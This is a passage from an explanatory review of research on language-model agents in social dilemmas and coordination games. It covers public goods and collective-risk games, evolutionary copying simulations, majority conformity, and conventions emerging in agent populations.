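Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without this kind of reasoning. Each model played a single-round game 100 times in a group of four, with a private return of 0.5.

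| Developer | Model without reasoning | Contributed | Model with reasoning | Contributed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

Two models from one developer may differ in more than their reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason by splitting the decision into steps. With 15 steps, it contributed 33% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the steps, and in one example they included ensuring its self-interest. The steps may therefore have introduced a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

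In the single round, o1 usually made the choice that theory predicts for a selfish player. That choice reduced earnings when the game continued. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, whose cooperation declined from round to round. However, the researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. An o1 agent that knew it would keep meeting the same partners might have cooperated more.

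In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, and three other models without step-by-step reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. People contributed 18.3 in the 2006 experiment on which the researchers based their game, but the conditions were not identical, so the figures are not directly comparable.

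More reasoning did not always reduce contributions. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. But at the highest setting, the model earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably explains the loss, because each punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target.

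### When the group should pay into the fund

A contribution to a public goods game always helps someone, so a model that contributes may be following a habit or acting out of concern for the others. To tell these apart, Huynh and colleagues used the collective-risk dilemma from the first section, in which some contributions help nobody. Six players start with 40 units each and pay up to 4 per round into a shared fund for ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120, they lose all the units they kept with probability *p*.

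The first section showed that an equal split beats nobody paying once *p* exceeds one half. The same threshold applies to the group however the players divide the payments. They start with 240 units between them and keep at most 120 if they reach the target. If they miss it, they keep at most 240(1 − *p*) on average, by paying nothing. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group if

120 > 240(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/2.

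Below that point, the group does best by paying nothing. At any level of risk, a total between 0 and 120 wastes everything the players put in.

When the risk *p* is above one half, an equal split of 20 units per player, or 2 per round, is an equilibrium, but not the only one. A player who paid nothing would keep 40(1 − *p*) units on average, so nobody gains by withdrawing if the payments total exactly 120 and no player pays more than 40*p*. That limit is 24 units at a risk of 60% and 36 at 90%.

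Paying is pointless when *p* is zero, because there is nothing to protect, and when the fund has reached 120 or can no longer reach it, because the outcome is settled. A model that pays in either situation cannot be protecting itself or the group.

### What the five models paid

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. They first had six copies of each model play at 11 levels of risk, from 0 to 100%. The table shows the average number of units each player contributed at three of these levels, and then the results for all 11.

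| Model | Paid at 0% risk | Paid at 10% | Paid at 90% | Games reaching the target | Share of best possible payoff lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | | |

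Every model except Grok paid about a fair share at every positive risk, and every model except Luna also paid when there was no risk. A strong dislike of risk could explain Luna's payments, since a player who has it might pay 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but it cannot explain why the other four models paid when there was no risk.

Qwen's agents almost always paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds, which usually brought the fund to 108. In the last round, 95% of them paid nothing. Every Qwen group would have reached the target if each agent had repeated its previous move. When the risk was 90%, the agents earned less than they would have if nobody had paid anything.

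People responded to the risk. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reported the original experiment, in which half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90% and none did when it was 10%. At 90%, when the target was worth reaching, groups of Haiku, Gemini and Grok always reached it, though Grok wasted most of its money doing so. Groups of Luna reached it in 70% of games and groups of Qwen never did, so four of the five models reached it more often than people.

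The same four models also reached the target in at least 80% of games when the risk was 10%, even though their groups would have done better to pay nothing. Human groups avoided that mistake, but they missed the target and so wasted whatever they had paid. The models played only with copies of themselves, and for imaginary money.

### Whether the wording of the prompt explains the payments

The standard prompt may have encouraged the models to pay. It said that the group "must" reach the target, called the loss a disaster and twice mentioned what an equal split would involve. Huynh and colleagues changed these features one at a time.

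No model paid significantly less without the two hints about an equal split. Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.8 units, and it now reached the target in every game, but it overpaid so much that its average payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2. Neutral wording changed little at zero risk, where 245 of 300 agents still paid something, compared with 240 under the standard prompt.

Stating a goal had a larger effect. When the researchers added to the neutral prompt that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered, Haiku and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk and Qwen's average fell to 4.8 units, while Grok still paid 36.7. At 10% risk, however, Haiku and Gemini went back to paying a fair share. Luna was the only model that paid little at 10% risk (7.7 units) and a fair share at 90% (20.1), as a player weighing the payoffs would. The researchers tested only one wording of the goal,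 so the result may depend on the exact phrase.

Some models could do the calculation but didn't act on it. In separate prompts, the researchers asked whether paying 2 every round and reaching the target gives a higher average payoff than paying nothing and missing it. Haiku answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. At a risk of 10%, the three models almost always answered that paying nothing was better, yet the agents that gave these answers paid an average of 20.1 units, nearly the same as the 20.3 they paid at a risk of 90%.

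Huynh and colleagues suggest that an equal split may be an obvious choice that models can work out without a hint, or that later training encourages them to contribute their share. Their experiments record only choices, so they can't show which explanation is right.

### What happens when the partners are not copies

As noted in the first section, self-play can't distinguish an agent that weighs the situation from one that follows a fixed rule. Six copies of an agent that always pays 2 would reach the target in every game, but none of them would respond to a change in incentives or partners.

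Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models adapt to their partners by placing one agent with five scripted partners who always paid the same amount. Paying nothing is the best response when the partners always pay 0, because the target is out of reach, and when they always pay 4, because the fund fills without the agent's help. An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted may reasonably pay at first to see what they do, so payments made after the outcome is settled are better evidence of a habit than early ones.

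When an agent's partners pay nothing, this usually happens after round six. By then, an agent that has paid 2 units each round has put 12 into the fund. The six players could add at most 24 units in each of the four remaining rounds, which would bring the fund to 108.

| Model | Paid when partners pay 0 | Of which after the outcome was settled | Paid when partners pay 4 | Of which after the outcome was settled |
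| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku | 7.8 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 13.9 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | 29.9 | 12.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Grok | 30.7 | 11.1 | 32.9 | 16.2 |

Haiku, Gemini and Luna almost stopped paying once their payments could make no difference. They varied their moves, although they responded much more to their partners than to the risk. Qwen paid more with partners who gave nothing than with partners who paid their fair share. The agent made the best possible response in only 186 of 1,000 scripted games, which included some with partners who paid 2 or copied the group's average. In all 186, the best response was to pay exactly a fair share.

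Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. One missed contribution is enough to make a group fail. If five agents contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 2 units a round for nine rounds and then stops, the total is 118, which is 2 units short, and everyone's savings are exposed to the lottery.

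Groups could make up this shortfall when other members paid more than their share. Five Haiku agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in all 30 games, because Haiku tends to pay slightly more than its share. One Grok agent was enough for five Qwen agents to succeed in 25 of 30 games. Grok's generous payments also allowed others to pay less. With five Grok partners, Luna paid an average of 10.5 units and Gemini 14.6.

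### Which model spreads when users copy the highest earner

Within a group, the player who pays less into the fund earns more, because everyone shares the same fund and lottery and payoffs differ only by what each player has kept. If users switch to whichever model earned more, this advantage could spread a model that harms its group.

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from the real games to simulate such copying in populations of six and 30 agents. The effect of population size is clearest with one Qwen agent among Gemini agents. Suppose the Qwen agent contributes 18 units, each Gemini agent contributes 20, and any group with the Qwen agent misses the target. In a population of six, every Gemini agent is in the Qwen agent's group. In a population of 30, each Gemini agent has only a 5 in 29 chance of being in that group. The average payoffs are as follows.

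| Agent | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 19.8 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemini, population of 6 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini, population of 30 | 19.7 | 18.3 | 16.9 |

In the population of six, Qwen always earns a little more than the agents it has harmed. In the larger population, most Gemini agents play in groups that reach the target, so at moderate or high risk they earn much more than Qwen. At low risk, missing the target reduces earnings so little that Qwen still earns more.

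The full simulations with all five models followed the same pattern. A population of six favoured Qwen, which tended to pay less than the others in its group. At a risk of 90%, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model had been chosen at random. A population of 30 favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%, but still favoured Qwen at 10%. The switch to Gemini happened at a population of only seven or eight agents. It did not hold in every version, as the favoured model could change when users responded only weakly to differences in earnings or when the researchers removed one of the five models. The games always had six players, so these simulations don't show what copying does when the groups grow too.

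## Hundreds of agents when users copy the most successful

Huynh and colleagues simulated copying with increasing numbers of users but kept six players in every game. Willis and colleagues fixed the population at 512 users and compared games of four players with games of 64. In both studies, users could switch to whatever had earned more for someone else. Willis and colleagues found that welfare efficiency stayed above one half in all three games tested when groups had four players, but fell below one quarter when they had 64.

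### Writing each strategy once

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced the method of having a model write a strategy that then runs as code, and used it for the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Willis and colleagues applied the method to games with many players, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini.

Each model wrote strategies for three games: the public goods game with *k* = 2, the threshold game in which half the group must contribute, and a shared-resource game. In the resource game, the stock starts at 4 units per player. At full stock, a player who cooperates takes 2 units and a player who defects takes 4. If everyone cooperates, the stock regrows completely and each player can keep taking 2 units every round. If everyone defects, nothing is left after the first round.

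The prompt asked for either a collective or a selfish strategy. To reduce the influence of any one word, the researchers used four synonyms for each, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or "opportunistic" and "self-interested". Strategies written for one synonym were almost always more similar to those for the other synonyms in its group than to those for the opposite group. The exception was "collective" in the resource game, for which all three models wrote strategies closer to the selfish ones.

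The researchers generated 512 strategies for each combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in total. Each strategy took one request for the description and one for the code, plus retries when the code failed. Asking a model for every move would have taken far more requests, because the agents make about 8 billion moves in 100 simulation runs of one game at one group size. On a server with 32 virtual processors, generating the strategies took one or two days and each analysis took a few hours.

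### How selfish agents change a group

Before simulating any copying, Willis and colleagues mixed collective and selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. For each model, they published the code of the strategies closest to its average behaviour in the public goods game, which shows how the mixture can affect the outcome.

GPT's collective strategy starts by cooperating and continues as long as at least half the group cooperated in the previous round. Its selfish strategy defects in the first two rounds and in the last. In between, it cooperates if at least half its opponents cooperated in each of the previous two rounds and the number cooperating did not fall. If fewer than half of them cooperate two rounds in a row, it defects for the rest of the game. Working through the code for a 20-round game with four players gives these results.

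| Collective players | Welfare efficiency | Each collective player's total | Each selfish player's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100% | 40 | – |
| 3 | 96% | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| 2 | 93% | 37 | 40 |
| 1 | 1% | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 0 | 0% | – | 20 |

Two collective players are enough to get two selfish ones to cooperate for 17 rounds. With only one collective player, cooperation ends after the first round. Other strategies have different tipping points, so the average over many samples changes more gradually than in this example.

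The models differed mainly in the strategies they wrote when asked to be selfish. Gemini's selfish strategies were far more likely than the others' to cooperate in the first round, and Willis and colleagues think this is why groups using Gemini's strategies did best, particularly in the public goods game. Small groups sharing a resource did well with Gemini's strategies even when all of them were selfish. In the threshold game, however, groups of 64 with a selfish majority never reached the target, whichever model had written the strategies.

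An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, tested six models, including older versions of Gemini and GPT. In the public goods game, groups made up only of selfish Claude strategies earned the lowest possible payoff, while groups of only selfish DeepSeek R1 strategies still achieved good welfare. All six models did worse in larger groups when sharing a resource. Only Claude's strategies reached the best outcome at every group size, and only when all of them were collective.

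GPT-5 Mini failed badly in the threshold game with 16 or more players. Some of its strategies followed a schedule, such as cooperating in even rounds if the player had an even number, although the prompt had ruled out such arrangements. These strategies then defected to punish players who did not follow the schedule, even though those players had no way of knowing it.

Willis and colleagues concluded from the February version that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put individual gain first. Part of the difference may come from how well the models follow instructions. When asked for exploitative strategies, Mistral 7B, one of the older models, wrote ones that were hardly exploitative and nearly the same as its collective strategies.

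### The copying rule

In the simulation, each of the 512 users has a model and an instruction. In every generation, each user's agent plays four games in randomly drawn groups, and users then compare payoffs. A user copies another user's model and instruction with the probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)</sup>),

where β sets the strength of selection. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, introduced this way of comparing pairs to cover everything from random copying to strict imitation of higher earners. If β is zero, the probability is one half whatever the payoffs. If β is very large, users copy anyone who earned more and nobody who earned less.

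Willis and colleagues set β to 1 and put payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. A user therefore has a 0.52 probability of copying someone who earned 0.1 more, and the largest possible gap raises this only to 0.73. Small differences still add up because each run lasts 2,000 generations. Some users also switch at random, which biologists call mutation, so a model or instruction that has died out can return.

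The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, then repeated it with other settings. The table gives the resulting welfare efficiency.

| Group size | Setting | Public goods | Threshold game | Shared resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Main result, β = 1 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| 4 | 16 games per generation | 63% | 57% | 90% |
| 4 | Weaker selection, β = 0.25 | 71% | 67% | 83% |
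| 4 | Stronger selection, β = 4 | 49% | 56% | 94% |
| 64 | Main result, β = 1 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| 64 | 16 games per generation | 4% | 23% | 14% |
| 64 | Weaker selection, β = 0.25 | 19% | 26% | 24% |
| 64 | Stronger selection, β = 4 | 1% | 24% | 8% |

In the threshold game, the large groups' efficiency of 23% is about what they would have scored if nobody had contributed. If none of the 64 players pays, everyone keeps one unit and efficiency is 24%. It is above zero because the worst outcome is for 31 players to pay and miss the target by one. In groups of four, efficiency is only 14% if nobody pays, so their 57% reflects cooperation.

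### Why the large groups did worse

Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to selection between groups. A group of only collective agents does much better than other groups, so other users copy its members. If half the users choose the collective instruction, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of containing only collective agents, while a group of 64 has a chance of about 1 in 18 quintillion.

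But a few excellent groups are not enough if their agents cooperate with everyone. Suppose some users' agents always contribute to the public good and the rest never do. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* uses the Price equation to separate two effects in such a game. Within each mixed group, contributors earn less than the others. But groups with more contributors earn more in total, which gives contributors an advantage between groups.

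With *k* = 2 and random groups of four, contributors lose 0.75 per round from the effect within groups and gain 0.25 from the effect between groups, a net loss of 0.5. In groups of 64, they lose 0.98 and gain 0.02, a net loss of 0.97. Selection between groups is much weaker in the larger groups, and it is too weak to save unconditional contributors in either case.

The collective agents can earn more only if they stop cooperating when too many others defect, as GPT's two published strategies illustrate. In every mixed group of four in the table above, selfish players earn slightly more than their collective partners. But a collective player needs only one other collective player for the group to succeed, whereas a selfish player needs two collective players. Averaging over random groups gives the following totals for 20 rounds.

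| Share of users who are collective | Collective player, groups of 4 | Selfish player, groups of 4 | Collective player, groups of 64 | Selfish player, groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 35.8 | 30.4 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| 30% | 31.4 | 24.6 | 19.6 | 20.6 |

Copying therefore favours the collective strategy in groups of four, at least until it becomes common enough for selfish players to benefit from it in most groups. In groups of 64, a single player rarely decides whether half the group cooperates. If 30% of users are collective, fewer than half the players cooperate in almost every group of this size, and a collective player only loses by cooperating in the first round.

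This calculation does not depend on an agent meeting only collective partners by luck in its four games. The results with 16 games per generation support the same interpretation, because welfare hardly changed even though such luck is much rarer over 16 games.

Part of the decline may come from the weaker private return in large groups. A player who defects in one round gains 0.5 in a group of four but 0.97 in a group of 64. If *k* rose with group size to keep the private return at 0.5, and half the users were collective, GPT's collective strategy would earn more than its selfish one in groups of 64 too. Willis and colleagues did not report this comparison in their copying simulations, so we can't use their results to separate the effects of more players and a weaker private return.

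In the resource game, one defector in a group of four reduces the next round's stock from 16 units to 13.5, which lowers a cooperator's harvest from 2 to 1.69. One defector among 64 lowers it only to 1.98. The defector gains 2 extra units in both cases, but in the larger group the loss to each of the others is much harder to notice and gives them less reason to react.

### Which strategies spread

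Welfare was sometimes high even when few users chose the collective instruction, because selfish agents can benefit the group if they recognise when cooperation is in their own interest. When groups of four shared a resource under strong selection, only 12% of users ended up with a collective agent, but welfare efficiency was 94%. Selfish Gemini agents made up 87% of the population and cooperated well enough to preserve the stock.

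In large groups, the successful selfish agents were much less cooperative. With 16 games per generation, selfish GPT agents made up 66% of the population in the public goods game and 79% in the threshold game. They defected more often than Gemini's selfish agents, and so earned slightly more in groups that were failing anyway.

The threshold game can accommodate some selfish agents because its best outcome needs only half the players to contribute. *Beneficial laggards*, a biological model of similar games, found that selection between groups can preserve a stable mixture of cooperators and free riders, and that free riders help their group when they keep it from contributing more than it needs. Willis and colleagues' groups of four seem to have reached a partly successful mixture, with 19% to 26% of users choosing a collective agent, depending on the settings. Some selfish agents must also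 have contributed, because so few collective agents could not have reached the target often enough on their own to raise efficiency above 50%.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Group size affected efficiency more than selection strength did. Increasing selection strength (β) from 0.25 to 4 changed efficiency by at most 22 percentage points in any game. Increasing group size from 4 to 64 lowered it by at least 32 points at every setting.

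Weaker selection preserved more collective agents. At β = 0.25, 53% of users in the four-player public goods game had a collective agent, close to the 50% that random copying would produce. This mostly reflects how little payoffs influenced users' choices. In groups of 64, the share was 23%, so even weak selection worked against collective agents.

The February version used a harsher copying rule, under which the 64 highest earners kept their agents and everyone else copied others in proportion to the others' payoffs. Efficiency again fell with group size, from 20%, 52% and 73% in groups of four to 12%, 20% and 5% in groups of 64. But the public goods result for small groups was far below the later version's 65%. Both the models and the copying rule changed between versions, so either could explain the difference. The exact percentages are a poor guide to what would happen outside the simulation.

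Several conditions made cooperation hard to sustain. The agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not punish one defector without punishing everyone. They could not communicate, and the models could not revise a failing strategy. The agents also knew which round was the last, and almost all selfish strategies defected in it. People or AI agents that can identify defectors might do better in groups of 64.

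All three models come from their developers' cheaper ranges, and the researchers ran them at low reasoning effort to save money. Stronger models might write strategies that sustain cooperation among more players, but they might also write selfish strategies that exploit others better. In the February version, Claude produced both the most successful collective strategies in the resource game and the exploitative strategies that most often took over the population.

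The copying rule also assumes that users can see what others earn and change models freely. Willis and colleagues point out that it leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs. Both would make users respond less to payoffs, as a lower β does. But at β = 0.25, efficiency in groups of 64 was still only 19% to 26%.

The researchers suggest that developers could build a preference for collective welfare into their models, through training or default instructions. They acknowledge that this would reduce what individual users earn. If only some developers did it, their users would have a reason to switch to a competitor, because users copy the most successful.

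### Why a larger population can help when a larger group does not

Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population favoured a fair-sharing model at moderate and high risk. Each game still had six players, so one player's contribution mattered as much as before, while the extra users formed more groups to compare. The finding therefore may not contradict Willis and colleagues' result, though it appears to.

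The 512 users in Willis and colleagues' study form either 128 groups of four or eight groups of 64. Having fewer groups might by itself have hurt cooperation, but a model in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* suggests that the effect would be small. In that model, members of small groups cooperate very little if there is only one group, and more as the number of groups rises. The benefit is proportional to (*M* − 1) / *M*, where *M* is the number of groups, so it levels off. The fraction is 0.88 for eight groups and 0.99 for 128. The model uses repeated games between pairs, so it is only a rough guide to games in which 64 players share one payoff.

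The two studies also used very different selection strengths, although both set β to 1. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) explains that multiplying all payoffs by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by that number. Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs in units, of which each player started with 40. A user in their study has a 0.88 probability of copying someone who kept 2 more units. If 40 units counted as 1, that probability would be 0.51. The fair-sharing model did not succeed under weak selection, so it might not have succeeded under Willis and colleagues' setting.

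Results from two-player games are more favourable to cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated copying in a population of 12. When the population started with equal numbers of each type and no moves went wrong, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents narrowly won the other two. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected from random copying alone.

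*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* also found lasting cooperation when 50 GPT-4o agents played in pairs on networks and their prompts evolved over 100 generations. However, the stability of that cooperation depended on the network and on the language of the prompts.

Zúñiga Bolívar and Willis and colleagues both tested GPT-5.4 Mini. In pairs, from an equal start and without random errors, its aggressive strategies won at most 12% of runs and its cooperative ones won 45% to 70%. With random errors in 10% of moves, the aggressive strategies won 14% to 31% and the cooperative ones 34% to 47%. In groups of 64, its selfish strategies took over most of the population in two of the three games. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying rule or the population size explains why the studies conflict. The number of players in each game is at least as plausible a cause, since an agent in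 a pair can retaliate against the one player who cheated it.

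## A thousand language models settling on one arbitrary choice

Groups of 64 did badly in the copying simulations because each agent could gain by defecting. In a 2026 study in *Science Advances*, De Marzo and colleagues got as many as 1,000 agents to agree in a task where no agent could gain by holding out.

At the start, half the agents support option k and half support option z. Each turn, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the others, under random names, with their current choices, and picks an option to support. The agent doesn't see its own current choice and has no memory of earlier turns. The researchers call the other agents "friends" in the prompt, but they offer no reward and never ask for agreement. They used letters as labels because models were strongly biased toward "yes" over "no", and they swapped the letters at random to cancel any smaller bias.

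In groups of 50, each agent chose about ten times. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it before the simulations ended.

### The majority force

If a share *s* of the group supports an option, the chance that the next agent chooses it is approximately

1 / (1 + e<sup>−2β(2*s* − 1)</sup>).

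De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. This β is unrelated to the selection strength β in the previous section, although the two formulas have the same shape. Agents choose at random when β is zero and always join the majority when it is very large. The formula fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so *s* is 0.6. If β is 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of choosing k. That is below the 60% who already support it, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 2, the chance is 69% and the lead tends to grow. The dividing line is β = 1. The table shows what the formula predicts for several values of β.

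| β | Chance of choosing an option with 60% support | Share it eventually settles at | Average dissenters among 50 | Average dissenters among 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% | 25 | 500 |
| 2 | 69% | 98% | 1.1 | 21 |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 83% | 99.97% | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Physicists use the same formula in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet. Each atom points up or down and is more likely to point the way most of the others do. Heat makes the directions more random, so a high β corresponds to a low temperature. Above a critical temperature the directions cancel out, and below it most atoms line up. Atoms have no goals, so a population can reach this kind of agreement without its members intending to.

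### How large a group could agree

A group can have a strong majority without being unanimous. At β = 2, about 2% of agents differ from the majority at any moment. If each did so independently, a group of 50 would be unanimous about a third of the time, but a group of 1,000 only about once in two billion checks. Accidental defections caused the same problem for large groups in the repeated public goods game.

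De Marzo and colleagues derive a threshold for β of half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. At this threshold, the average number of dissenters falls to about one. Above it, adding agents hardly delays agreement, but below it the expected time to agree grows exponentially with group size, so a large group will in practice never agree. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which lowered the largest group size that could reach agreement.

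| Model | Largest group likely to agree | β needed at that size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No limit found up to 1,000 | – |

The evidence is thinnest for the largest groups, because the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo in only three runs with 500 agents and one with 1,000. Prompt wording also mattered for some models. Llama 3 70B's curve was very different with two of the five wordings.

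An inability to count doesn't explain these limits. When the researchers asked for the more frequent letter in closely balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, yet only GPT-4 Turbo followed the majority in the main experiment. The researchers didn't ask the agents to agree, so a model that chose at random was not failing at its task. The limits therefore reflect how models tend to behave under this prompt, and may be a poor guide to how large a group could agree if it tried.

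De Marzo told Dolan that goals or rewards should make coordination easier (*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, 2026). *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Its agents had to agree on a number and had no preference about which one. They did not agree reliably even when none of them tried to disrupt agreement, and larger groups were less reliable.

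All four models in the table date from 2024. Later studies have tested newer models for conformity, but in smaller groups and without estimating these limits.

### The comparison with Dunbar's number

The claim that agents coordinate "beyond human scale" depends on Dunbar's number, a limit on personal relationships that Robin Dunbar derived from the relation between brain structure and group size in primates. De Marzo and colleagues also treat it as the size of the largest group in which people can reach agreement spontaneously.

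The group size at which agreement broke down rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and people fell close to the same line. But the human point counts relationships, not the size at which a group stops agreeing, so the graph can't show that the two limits have the same cause.

The agents had no relationships to maintain. Each read a complete list of choices. A person with a running tally of k and z could also follow the majority without knowing anyone on the list. ScienceAlert, reporting on the study, notes that Dunbar's number is debated and that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions.

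### Conventions that spread from pair to pair

Agents can also reach agreement without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. At each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, but its prompt doesn't mention a larger population.

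Groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested: three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of up to 200 did so at a similar speed.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In one test, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose the letters Q and M about equally often, but after two meetings they favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the letters reversed chose Q only 45% of the time. Across all such histories, agents chose M 56% of the time, and further meetings increased that advantage.

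Critics objected that the models might be reproducing patterns from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites these uneven outcomes among initially unbiased agents as evidence against this. The standard theory predicts that every letter will win equally often, so merely recalling the theory would not explain the uneven outcomes.

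Ashery and colleagues then tested whether a few agents could overturn an established convention by always using the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. The Llama 3 groups had 48 members, so 2% was a single agent. The researchers cite an experiment in which the threshold for people was about 25%.

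The winning word became more predictable in larger groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how models choose after every possible history and used those probabilities to simulate much larger populations. Above a threshold that ranged from two agents to about 10,000, the same word won every time. Individual Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Almost all populations reached agreement, though large Llama populations often failed to agree on two of the eleven word pairs.

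### Why agreeing is different from cooperating

The naming game is a coordination game. If an agent's partner picks Q, the agent earns 100 points by picking Q and loses 50 by picking M, so matching is best for both. The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment had no payoffs. Neither experiment can show whether an agent would give something up for the group.

Following the majority could help or harm cooperation in a social dilemma. Suppose k meant "contribute" and z meant "keep", and agents with β = 2 based their choices only on what the others did. A group that started with 60% contributing would tend to end with about 98% contributing, and one that started with 40% would tend to end with about 2%. In a real dilemma, the extra payoff from keeping would make selfish agents more likely to choose z, so contributors might need a larger lead at the start.

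Outside these experiments, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were being tested worked together in the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, and some gave up their own task for the group, according to Mother Jones.

### How conformity can settle a group on a bad choice

Agents often prefer one option before they see what others think. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this preference to the formula as a number *h*, so that the chance of choosing the preferred option becomes

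1 / (1 + e<sup>−2β(2*s* − 1 + *h*)</sup>).

When β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses its preferred option 69% of the time. If only 10% of the group supports that option, the chance falls to 8%, so support shrinks further and the group stays with the option its members like less. With a stronger preference of *h* = 0.4, the chance at 10% support is 17%, and the preferred option recovers. For β = 2, the outcome changes at about *h* = 0.27.

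The researchers tested nine models, including the newer GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 100 pairs of opinions. By this calculation, a group could get stuck on the less preferred opinion for about 60% of pairs with Gemini and 30% with GPT-5 Mini. In simulations with 50 agents, the boundary correctly separated most groups that stayed stuck from those that recovered.

The researchers created the unpopular majority themselves by starting these groups with 95% of agents on the less preferred side. They call the result "misalignment", which here means only that a group went against its members' leanings. The pairs included cats and dogs as well as political questions.

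A temporary majority can have a lasting effect. In one simulation, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The 50 switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. On another question, where Gemma strongly preferred renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.
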